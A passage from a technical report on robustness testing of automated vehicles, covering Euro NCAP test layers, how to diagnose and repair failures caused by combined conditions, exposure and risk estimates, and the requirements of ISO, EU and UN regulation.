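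This shows that an empty test track is unrealistic, but not that poles contribute to crashes. Streets where nobody gets hit have poles too, and the study has no comparison group. Petersson and colleagues also chose the cases for their variety, not at random, and say that the sample isn't representative.

### What the track research found

Palao and colleagues summarise research on four cars, which they label A to D. It used two basic tests: an adult running out from the far side of the road and a stationary car ahead. For the pedestrian, they list 14 variations:

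- two kinds of speed bump
- a parked car, a roadside object, cones, and a stopped oncoming car
- a high-visibility jacket and a dark dress
- a pedestrian whose legs don't move, a couple, a person jogging on the spot, and a cyclist who partly hides the pedestrian
- gentle and moderate weaving by the test car, which shifts its path by about 0.2 or 0.4 m.

For the stationary car, the variations included similar clutter and weaving, as well as rotating the target by 45°, 135° or 180°. The researchers graded each car's result by the share of runs in which performance fell: none, less than half, more than half or all. They don't give the number of runs, so "more than half" could mean two runs out of three or twenty out of thirty.

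Cars that did well in the basic tests usually kept doing well unless they had little time to react, for example when a hidden pedestrian appeared from the near side and would be hit at 25 per cent of the car's width. Some cars did much worse after changes that left the main danger the same, such as adding traffic cones along the car's path, an object that partly hid the pedestrian, or, in a test with a cyclist from the far side, a parked car on the near side. Small rotations of the target or a different layout could also have what Palao and colleagues call a disproportionately large effect. These may be non-robust responses, but without the margins before and after each change, they can't be distinguished from those of a car that was merely close to its performance limit.

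Palao and colleagues also report that decision and control layers more often caused larger losses than perception layers, particularly changes to the target's speed, heading or starting position. They do not explain why, and they say it is too early to conclude firmly which type matters more.

The worked example suggests a possible reason. A faster pedestrian leaves every car with less time, whatever its sensors, whereas a pole or a dark dress affects only cars whose detectors have trouble with it. Changes that affect perception would then be harmless for most cars and severe for a few, which is roughly the pattern the research describes.

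A sensor study, *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* (Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, 2026), partly supports this explanation. The researchers mounted one production-grade camera and one radar on a saloon, used car targets with and without the layers, and compared the sensors' output with satellite positioning accurate to about 2 cm. Darkness made the camera much worse. Rotating the target reduced the camera's detection rate at 100 to 150 m and increased its distance errors at shorter distances. The other layers made no significant difference to the camera, and the radar changed little overall. If faster or displaced targets hardly affect the sensors, the losses in whole cars probably arise later, in prediction and braking decisions. But two sensors can't represent all cars, and the study didn't test pedestrians.

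The comparison between the two types of layer also depends on how researchers classify each change. In the research on the four cars, a rotated target counted as a perception change. The 2026 protocol puts heading under decision and control, although Perez and colleagues found that it affects the camera. Moving that one change to the other group could alter which group looks worse.

The public evidence for the comparison is thin. The only decision and control changes in Palao and colleagues' list of variations are the weaving tests, in which the target moves as usual. For the effects of target motion on pedestrian tests, they cite Petersson and colleagues, whose paper contains crash data but no track results. That paper in turn cites the final report of VERDAS, a project that tested three systems on the track. In a summary, Vinnova's *VErification methods for Robust Driver Assist System performance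 (VERDAS)*, the project's members report that environment parameters affected the pedestrian tests most, which appears to be the opposite finding. Differences in the cars and in the sizes of the changes could explain this. Nobody has put 3 km/h of walking speed and a 23 cm pole on a common scale, so "more harmful" may only mean that the testers chose a bigger change.

### What the programme can miss

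Euro NCAP applies one layer at a time. The ten layers in the nearside test, each either present or absent, give 1,024 combinations, though some make little sense, such as low sun with headlamp glare at night. The programme defines 11 of these combinations, which are the plain test and each layer alone. The standard track procedure uses at most two of the 11 for a given car and time of day. Petersson and colleagues acknowledge that making a single change limits how many of the important mechanisms the 2026 tests can cover.

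Covering pairs of track layers might not need more runs. Euro NCAP already plans five runs for this scenario, three in the standard range and two in the extended range, and the five-test covering array described earlier could cover the four track layers in those runs. After a failure, though, the laboratory would need more runs to find out which layer caused it, and a manufacturer could fairly object to losing points for one layer when another was responsible.

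Single runs are also weak evidence about each layer. A car that fails 20 per cent of the time with a layer has a 51 per cent chance of passing three runs. A car that fails 5 per cent of the time has a 14 per cent chance of failing at least one of the three and losing the layer. The protocol allows extra runs after a disappointing result without a layer, but not when a layer is applied.

The colours also don't show changes in the safety margin. A car that stops 5 m short of the pedestrian in the plain test and 20 cm short with the layer added is rated green both times. Laboratories could show the difference by also recording how far from the pedestrian the car stops.

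For perception layers, the evidence comes mainly from the manufacturer. Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) requires at least three video clips of 3 to 5 seconds for each claimed layer and type of road user, showing that the system recognises the object. The manufacturer also describes its test methods and data, but may withhold figures it considers commercially sensitive. Euro NCAP sets no minimum detection rate. It accepts some loss of performance if the function remains at least partly available and the manufacturer can justify the loss.

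Three clips show that recognition is possible in the rain, for example, but not how often it fails. Even if the clips were chosen at random, three successes would rule out only failure rates above 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, but the manufacturer chooses them. Recognition also doesn't guarantee that the car brakes in time. Euro NCAP leaves appearance, among other layers, to such evidence, although two of the three cars in the American experiment on clothing and street lighting failed to slow for reflective strips. Palao and colleagues concede that Euro NCAP is "not fully independent" in this part of the assessment and call the arrangement transitional.

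Euro NCAP also relies on the manufacturer for the fastest and most dangerous tests, which it calls "corner cases", a term BSI uses differently. These are tests in which the moving targets can't go fast enough or a collision might damage equipment or injure people, and they include all head-on tests. The manufacturer has to support its claims with simulations or its own track data.

Finally, the layers add little to a car's score. Each of the ten in the nearside pedestrian test is worth about 1 per cent of that test's score, so a car could lose every layer point and still score 90 per cent. Six of the ten depend mainly on the manufacturer's evidence. Palao and colleagues accept that a car may earn a moderate to good rating with limited robustness. A buyer therefore can't infer from a high overall score that a car copes well with small changes.

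### Reasons for the limits, and plans for 2029

Euro NCAP's main reasons are repeatability and cost. A rating has to come out the same in any approved laboratory, but laboratories can't reproduce the same natural rain or low sun on demand. The VERDAS researchers chose poles, bollards and parked cars partly because a laboratory can put them in exactly the same place for every test.

The tests in the July 2026 protocol already add up to about 129 track runs per car for frontal collisions alone, without repeats. Euro NCAP assessed more than 120 vehicles in 2025, and at that rate that would be over 15,000 runs a year. Testing all six pairs of track layers in three cells of the nearside pedestrian scenario would add 18 runs per car by day and 18 by night. Palao and colleagues also say that a gradual introduction gives manufacturers time to improve their systems.

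For 2029, Euro NCAP plans to add robustness layers to the low-speed tests. Its early research on variations in these tests, such as target acceleration, covered only one car. Euro NCAP also expects to give robustness more weight in future ratings and to rely less on manufacturers' data. From 2029, it aims to replace separate test points with ranges. A manufacturer would declare the speeds, impact locations and headings that its system can handle, and Euro NCAP would assess large numbers of combinations within those ranges, adding darkness or bad weather. This would come much closer to testing for failures caused by combinations of conditions, but most of the runs would have to be simulated. Petersson and colleagues point out that simulating clutter and obstructions requires accurate sensor models, which are still under development.

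Two follow-up projects are preparing material for the new tests. Vinnova's *VErification methods for Robust Driver Assist System performance 2 (VERDAS 2)* describes a project that ended in October 2026 and developed tests with cyclists, some of which are already in use. Vinnova's *Verification methods for robust driver assist system performance 3 (VERDAS 3)* describes an ongoing review of crashes with pedestrians, cyclists, motorcycles and cars to find situations that the 2026 tests still leave out. That project will propose both track tests and simulations.

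## Diagnosing, correcting and accepting a sensitivity

A failing combination found in a search or a track test usually includes conditions that did not contribute to the failure. Engineers have to remove these before deciding what to repair. After the repair, they have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Reducing a failure to its essential conditions

The tester restores values to the baseline and checks whether the car still fails. Suppose the baseline is 40 km/h on a dry road by day, with a pedestrian in pale clothing. A search finds a collision in which six values differ from the baseline: a speed of 60 km/h, darkness, dark clothing, oncoming headlights, a parked van and worn lane markings.

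Let either dark clothing or oncoming headlights cut the invented car's detection range at night from 30 m to 22 m, and let both together cut it no further. The car needs 26 m to stop from 60 km/h, so it stops 4 m too late. The tester, who doesn't know the cause, restores one value at a time and leaves the other five as they were:

| Restored value | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | −4.0 m |
| Speed of 40 km/h | 8.6 m |
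| Daylight | 24.0 m |
| Pale clothing | −4.0 m |
| No oncoming headlights | −4.0 m |
| No van | −4.0 m |
| Clear lane markings | −4.0 m |

The car fails to stop in time when speed and darkness combine with either the clothing or the headlights. With speed and darkness alone, it stops with 4 m to spare. Clothing and headlights each looked irrelevant because removing one left the other, which was enough to shorten the detection range.

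To avoid this mistake, the tester keeps each restored value if the car still fails with it. The tester removes the van first, then the worn markings, then the dark clothing, and the car still fails each time. When the tester also removes the headlights, the car passes, so the tester puts them back. This reduces the failure to a combination of 60 km/h, darkness and oncoming headlights. Removing the headlights before the clothing would have led to 60 km/h, darkness and dark clothing instead. Both combinations need a repair, so after finding one, the tester should repeat the process from the original failure with the headlights off.

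Restoring values in groups can save runs. Suppose 16 values differ from the baseline and three of them matter. Testing the values one at a time takes 16 runs. The tester could instead restore four groups of four, then test individual values only in the groups that made the car pass. This takes 8 runs if the three values share a group, but still 16 if they are in three different groups. Grouping values that probably act in the same way, such as everything that affects the camera, therefore helps. Some values, such as heavy rain and a wet road, have to change together anyway.

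Chance can mislead the tester here too. If a combination fails in 80 per cent of runs, a single run after an irrelevant change has a 20 per cent chance of passing, which would make the change look essential. The chance of three such passes in a row is only 0.8 per cent.

Finally, the tester moves the remaining values gradually towards the baseline. With oncoming headlights at night, the invented car can stop from speeds up to 54 km/h, so the problem begins just above that speed, below the 60 km/h in the original report.

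### Locating the responsible element

In a simulator, engineers can replace one part of the driving software with an ideal version and repeat the failing run. Perfect perception takes the pedestrian's position directly from the simulator. A reference planner is a simple one whose behaviour engineers understand well, such as a planner that never exceeds 50 km/h at night. If perfect perception reaches 50 m, the reduced failure with headlights gives these results:

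| Perception | Planner | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Car's own | Car's own | −4.0 m |
| Perfect | Car's own | 24.0 m |
| Car's own | Reference | 2.8 m |
| Perfect | Reference | 30.8 m |

Either replacement prevents the collision, so the failure cannot be traced to one part alone. The car drives too fast for the distance at which it detects the pedestrian. Engineers can fix whichever part is easier to fix reliably. Waymo's school-bus failure also depended on two parts of the software.

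If the car passes only when engineers replace both parts, each part's weakness is enough to cause the failure on its own. If the car still fails, the cause may be the brakes, the steering or the simulator, or the collision may have been unavoidable for any car.

Perfect perception may detect a pedestrian who is still behind a van, so the simulator should hide anything that the real sensors have no line of sight to. Engineers can then correct only missed detections, only position errors or only delay to find out which kind of error causes the failure.

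This method needs a boundary between perception and planning, which a network that steers directly from camera images may not have. Japan has summarised the views of governments and industry on such end-to-end systems for the UN's vehicle-regulation forum. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations, both groups consider root cause analysis important but do not want end-to-end systems treated as a special case.

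The responsible part may also be one that was set aside in an earlier analysis. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, studied a hands-free Level 2 driver assistance feature. In their analysis of hardware and software faults, they put unintended activation in the lowest category, which requires only ordinary quality management, because the driver remains responsible. But when they analyzed functional insufficiencies, they found that the same feature could contribute to severe injuries.

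### Lower speeds and additional sensors

Before choosing a remedy, engineers can calculate whether it could work. On a wet road at night, the hypothetical car has to slow from 60 to 48 km/h or detect the pedestrian 14 m earlier. A faster computer alone would not be enough, because even a reaction time of zero would save only 8 m.

Lowering the speed is often the quickest remedy. The car can safely drive at 60 km/h on a wet road by day or a dry road at night, so it needs to slow down only on a wet road at night. To do this, it must recognise both conditions. A car that infers a wet road from falling rain will drive too fast at night when the rain has stopped but the road is still wet.

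Longer following gaps have a similar benefit, but more drivers may cut in. At 60 km/h, doubling the gap from 1.5 to 3 seconds lengthens it from 25 m to 50 m. Tests of this remedy should therefore include cut-ins on wet nights.

A better or additional sensor can extend the detection range, but the result depends on how the software combines the sensors. Suppose two sensors each miss 10 per cent of pedestrians on wet nights and each report a non-existent pedestrian once per 1,000 km. If their errors are independent, the rule for braking makes a large difference:

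| Car brakes if | Pedestrians missed | False reports per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| The first sensor reports a pedestrian | 10% | 1 |
| Either sensor does | 1% | 2 |
| Both sensors do | 19% | Almost none |

The "either" rule prevents more collisions with pedestrians but doubles the false reports, each of which may cause hard braking in front of another vehicle. Lowering a detector's threshold has the same drawback. If the invented detector required a score of 0.45 instead of 0.50, it would report the pedestrian who scores 0.46 in rain at dusk, but also every shadow and signpost that scores between 0.45 and 0.50 in any weather.

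The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) limits this side effect in driverless vehicles, which must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for an object they can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. The authority tests this with and without a vehicle ahead. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft of ISO 21448, includes a worked example of how to set and validate an acceptable rate of false activation for emergency braking systems. A tester who fixes a system's failure to detect a pedestrian should therefore also repeat the false-braking tests.

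### Retraining

Retraining can produce large improvements, at least in simulation. In their 2025 study of image perturbations, Lambertenghi and colleagues also retrained the network that controlled steering and speed. They drove it on two new roads with perturbed images while a conventional controller calculated the correct commands, then trained it once through on the new data. The share of test roads it completed rose in every kind of weather, including these:

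| Simulated weather | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 64% | 78% |
| Fog | 14% | 57% |
| Rain | 42% | 78% |
| Snow | 35% | 78% |

The network improved in the simulator's weather conditions, which were not in the retraining data, although the perturbations included image filters that imitate fog and snow.

Part of the gain may come from retraining on more roads, because results improved in normal weather too. A comparison with a second network retrained on the same roads without perturbations would have shown how much of the gain this explains. The percentages are also based on only about 14 roads, so each road counts for about 7 percentage points.

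Retraining may have made the steering less steady. In normal weather, the jitter in the car's position rose from 2.3 to 5.2 per cent of the lane width. But Lambertenghi and colleagues measured jitter only in completed runs, and the retrained network completed more roads. If the additional roads were harder, they would have raised the average even with no change in steering on the others.

The study perturbed images in one way at a time, so it doesn't show whether retraining on combinations works better. If every wet-night image added for retraining contains a pedestrian, the network may learn to associate wet nights with pedestrians and brake for reflections. The added data should also include plenty of wet nights without pedestrians.

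### Steadier decisions

Smoothing and hysteresis reduce flickering in decisions. With hysteresis, a detector might accept a pedestrian at a score of 0.50 and keep the detection until the score falls below 0.40. The pedestrian then no longer disappears and reappears when the score wavers between 0.46 and 0.52. But a phantom that reaches 0.50 also lasts longer, and hysteresis doesn't help detect a pedestrian whose score never rises above 0.46.

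Smoothing averages the scores of several images, which makes the car's decisions steadier but delays detection. Suppose a detector takes 10 images a second and averages the last five. When a pedestrian comes into view and the score jumps from 0 to 0.90, the average passes 0.50 only at the third image, 0.2 s later than without smoothing. At 60 km/h, the car travels 3.3 m in that time. On a dry road at night, the invented car's margin shrinks from 4.0 m to 0.6 m, and its highest safe speed falls from 65 to just under 61 km/h.

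### Restricting the operating conditions

The surest immediate remedy is often to stop driving in the combination of conditions that causes the failure. Zoox, for example, kept its robotaxis off faster roads until it had updated the software. ISO lists functional restrictions among the measures for improving safety, along with changing the system and handing control to a person, which is not an option in a vehicle without a driver.

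A restriction works only if the vehicle detects when it applies. Abbaspour and colleagues describe how a system that misclassifies its surroundings as suitable could activate hands-off driving where the driver still needs to steer. If the same dirty camera causes the system to miss pedestrians and underestimate the rain, the restriction may fail when it is needed.

Conditions can also change during a journey. The European Commission requires a driverless vehicle to detect the limits of its operational design domain, including rain, light level and fog, and to stop safely when it reaches them. If a company excludes wet nights and rain begins at 10 p.m., its whole fleet may have to stop at about the same time. Approval tests must therefore also confirm that vehicles do not disrupt traffic, for example by blocking lanes with too many of these stops.

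### Retesting around the repair

Repeating only the failed test can give false reassurance. In the earlier example, the car's detector sees the pedestrian late at 62 km/h or more on a dry road at night, so the car's margin drops by 15 m. After engineers retrain the detector, the car stops in time from 62 km/h, but the drop may only have moved to 64 km/h. Tests at 62 and 63 km/h would not reveal this, so the tester has to repeat the whole series of speeds and compare the margins before and after the repair.

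The tester should also retest:

- the other minimal combinations from the same failure, such as dark clothing in place of headlights
- joint changes to the values around the repaired point
- the baseline and the single-factor limits, in case the repair weakened ordinary performance
- situations in which the car should not brake.

Some of these tests should be new to the developers. Once they have used a failing case to design or train a repair, passing that case is only weak evidence that the system will handle similar cases.

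If a combination used to fail in only 10 per cent of runs, the tester needs 29 passes in a row after the repair for good evidence that it has helped.

Waymo's recalls over school buses and closed freeway lanes show that problems can persist after an update. The public records don't show whether the updates failed, moved the problem to other conditions or left a different cause unfixed.

### Estimating how often the combination occurs

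To judge the remaining risk, the tester first estimates how often the car will meet the failing combination. Suppose a repaired car may still hit pedestrians on wet roads at night above 50 km/h. Separate records show that 25 per cent of driving hours are dark, 15 per cent are on wet roads and 40 per cent are above 50 km/h, and that a pedestrian crosses close ahead 0.02 times per hour. Treating all four as independent gives one estimate, and joint records give another:

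| Quantity | If independent | From joint records |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving in the dark | 25% | 25% |
| Share of dark driving on wet roads | 15% | 30% |
| Share of that driving above 50 km/h | 40% | 60% |
| Pedestrians close ahead per hour in those conditions | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Encounters per hour of all driving | 0.00030 | 0.00045 |

In this invented example, wet, dark and fast driving is three times as common as independence predicts, because roads dry more slowly at night and lighter traffic allows higher speeds. Fewer pedestrians are out in these conditions, which halves the encounters per hour of such driving. Together, these effects produce one encounter in about 2,200 hours instead of one in 3,300. A tester who corrected for weather and speed but not for pedestrians would overestimate the encounters by a factor of two.

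### Severity and an acceptable failure rate

The next step is to estimate how often an encounter leads to serious harm. Suppose the repaired car passes 30 runs in a row, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 10 per cent, and that 2 per cent of these collisions would kill the pedestrian. The highest compatible rate of deaths is then

0.00045 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The European Commission suggests an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation from all causes combined, though manufacturers may use other measures if they can justify them. The tester would need about 270 runs without a failure to show that this combination alone stays within that limit. The estimate that assumes independence would make 180 runs seem enough.

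In practice, one combination can't take up the whole limit. If it may contribute 1 per cent of the limit, the tester needs about 27,000 runs without a failure. That many runs require simulation, so the result depends on how well the simulator reproduces wet roads and headlights.

The decision also depends on which acceptance principle a company uses. Abbaspour and colleagues list several that companies use with ISO 21448. Under a positive risk balance, the benefits of a system must outweigh the risks it adds. This could allow a car that is worse than human drivers on wet nights but much better at other times. Under the principle "as low as reasonably practicable", engineers would still have to fix the weakness if they could do so at reasonable cost.

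EU law restricts such trade-offs. A manufacturer must show that its system does not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. A weakness on wet nights would then count against the system even if its average were excellent, but only if the assessor treats wet nights as a separate scenario. If the assessor includes them in a broader scenario such as "pedestrian crossing", good daytime results can hide the weakness.

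### Combinations nobody has tried

Exposure estimates cover only combinations that somebody has identified. Statisticians can estimate how much remains unseen from how often new combinations still appear. Suppose a fleet records 5,000 encounters with pedestrians and sorts them by weather, light, speed and type of road. If 40 combinations have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next encounter has a combination not yet in the records is roughly

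40 / 5,000 = 0.8 per cent.

This is the Good–Turing estimate. It assumes that future driving resembles the recorded driving, so it doesn't apply to a new city or season. It also depends on the categories, so combining all wet weather into one would lower the estimate without making the car any safer. The estimate doesn't measure whether the car would fail in the unseen combinations.

### Requirements in voluntary standards

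ISO 21448 (current first edition, June 2022) separates known scenarios from unknown ones. Its clause on known scenarios has separate parts for sensing, planning, actuation and the complete system, so a failure in one part can help locate the cause. Another clause covers the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios, and a third covers monitoring after release. The standard's definition of a triggering condition allows for several conditions that develop gradually.

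For each hazard, the company sets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour, and a validation target, such as a number of test hours without hazardous behaviour. The 2021 draft put its guidance on choosing and sampling scenario parameters in an annex marked "informative", meaning it was advice, not a requirement. The bibliography of the published standard includes a NIST report on combinatorial testing.

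UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL Standards & Engagement, instead requires a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It lists topics that the argument must address but does not prescribe a set of road tests or a pass mark. An assessor can ask why the developer believes that untested combinations are safe, but the standard does not specify how many tested combinations would be enough.

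### Requirements in EU law

The EU regulation addresses combinations more directly. It requires pass and fail criteria that apply to "all safety-relevant combinations of parameters", not just those tested. The manufacturer declares the system's limits, and the approval authority then chooses different combinations of speed, target position, road curvature and other parameters. The tests must provide "sufficient test coverage", but the regulation does not quantify this, for example as two-way coverage. The manufacturer has to demonstrate that the vehicle remains under safe control in untested conditions.

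Some of the numerical requirements combine conditions without mentioning it. When a vehicle cuts in, a driverless car with seated and belted passengers must avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.25 s,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second and 6 m/s² is the assumed braking. For a difference of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 s, and it applies in all environmental conditions. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, however, a car can brake at only 3.9 m/s² and would need 2.37 s. A car that starts to react only at the moment of the cut-in can't meet the requirement by braking on such a road. It has to react earlier, or the manufacturer has to exclude roads that slippery.

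The EU amended the regulation in March 2026, mainly for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires tests with an object behind a curve, on a ramp, and behind a curve on a ramp. The third test explicitly combines the conditions of the first two. The authority can require additional conditions. Automated parking is the first driverless use that the EU has decided to exempt from its limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type.

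### Requirements in the UN's rules

The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted its first rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate agreement whose members include the United States. The rules require a system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

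Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object under the underlying treaty. That fits the January 2027 date in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

The UN texts depend less on fixed tests than the EU regulation does. One of the drafting group's chairs says in the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that the UN texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A late proposal for the global regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

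Much of the detail on parameter variation is in proposals for interpreting the rules. Under one proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, an assessor could ask for evidence on scenarios that the manufacturer had not tested. The assessor could also vary initial conditions, parameter ranges and environmental assumptions, at the edge of the operational design domain or beyond it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a related European Commission proposal would let assessors choose confirmatory tests based on the system's design and the claims in its safety case, and run some of them in simulation.

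These proposals are not binding. The forum's working group was due to consider a revised guidance document in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### Whether passing a declared set of scenarios is enough

Supporters of a declared set can point out that every manufacturer faces the same tests and that any competent laboratory can repeat them. An authority can also refuse approval for a clear reason, without judging a long argument from the manufacturer. China has moved in this direction. According to Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026), the Chinese national standard adds uniform test scenarios to the UN's combination of test methods. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the standard, GB 44721:2026, covers Levels 3 and 4 and applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

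The main objection is that a system can pass every declared scenario and still fail in conditions between them. The EU regulation's basic pedestrian requirement shows how much the chosen limits can exclude. A driverless vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If the pedestrian is faster and the collision therefore cannot be avoided, the vehicle may only have to make it less severe. In the German crash data behind Euro NCAP's tests, pedestrians coming from the right were moving at 7.1 km/h on average. A vehicle could therefore meet the basic requirement and still fail to avoid many crashes of this kind.

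Manufacturers can also tune a system to tests they know in advance, which is why Euro NCAP added variations. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international federation of motoring organisations (FIA), the federation's advocacy director calls the UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not "the definitive validation of this technology".

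A safety case can cover far more combinations than a track programme, but the company seeking approval supplies most of the evidence. It chooses the parameters, builds the simulator and decides which failures to group together. An assessor who can't request other combinations may see only those the system handles well.

A declared set is more informative when the authority chooses tests from it at random, after the manufacturer has finalised the software. If the authority draws 30 combinations evenly from the declared ranges and the vehicle passes them all, the authority can be 95 per cent confident that the vehicle would fail in at most about 10 per cent of the combinations in those ranges. Thirty passes in published tests don't support this estimate, because the manufacturer may have prepared for exactly those cases.

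Even the random draw covers only the parameters on the list, and a 10 per cent failure rate would be far too high for common situations. Passing a declared set is therefore good evidence of basic competence but not enough for approval on its own. The authority also needs large-scale simulation, records from the road and the power to choose combinations the manufacturer did not.
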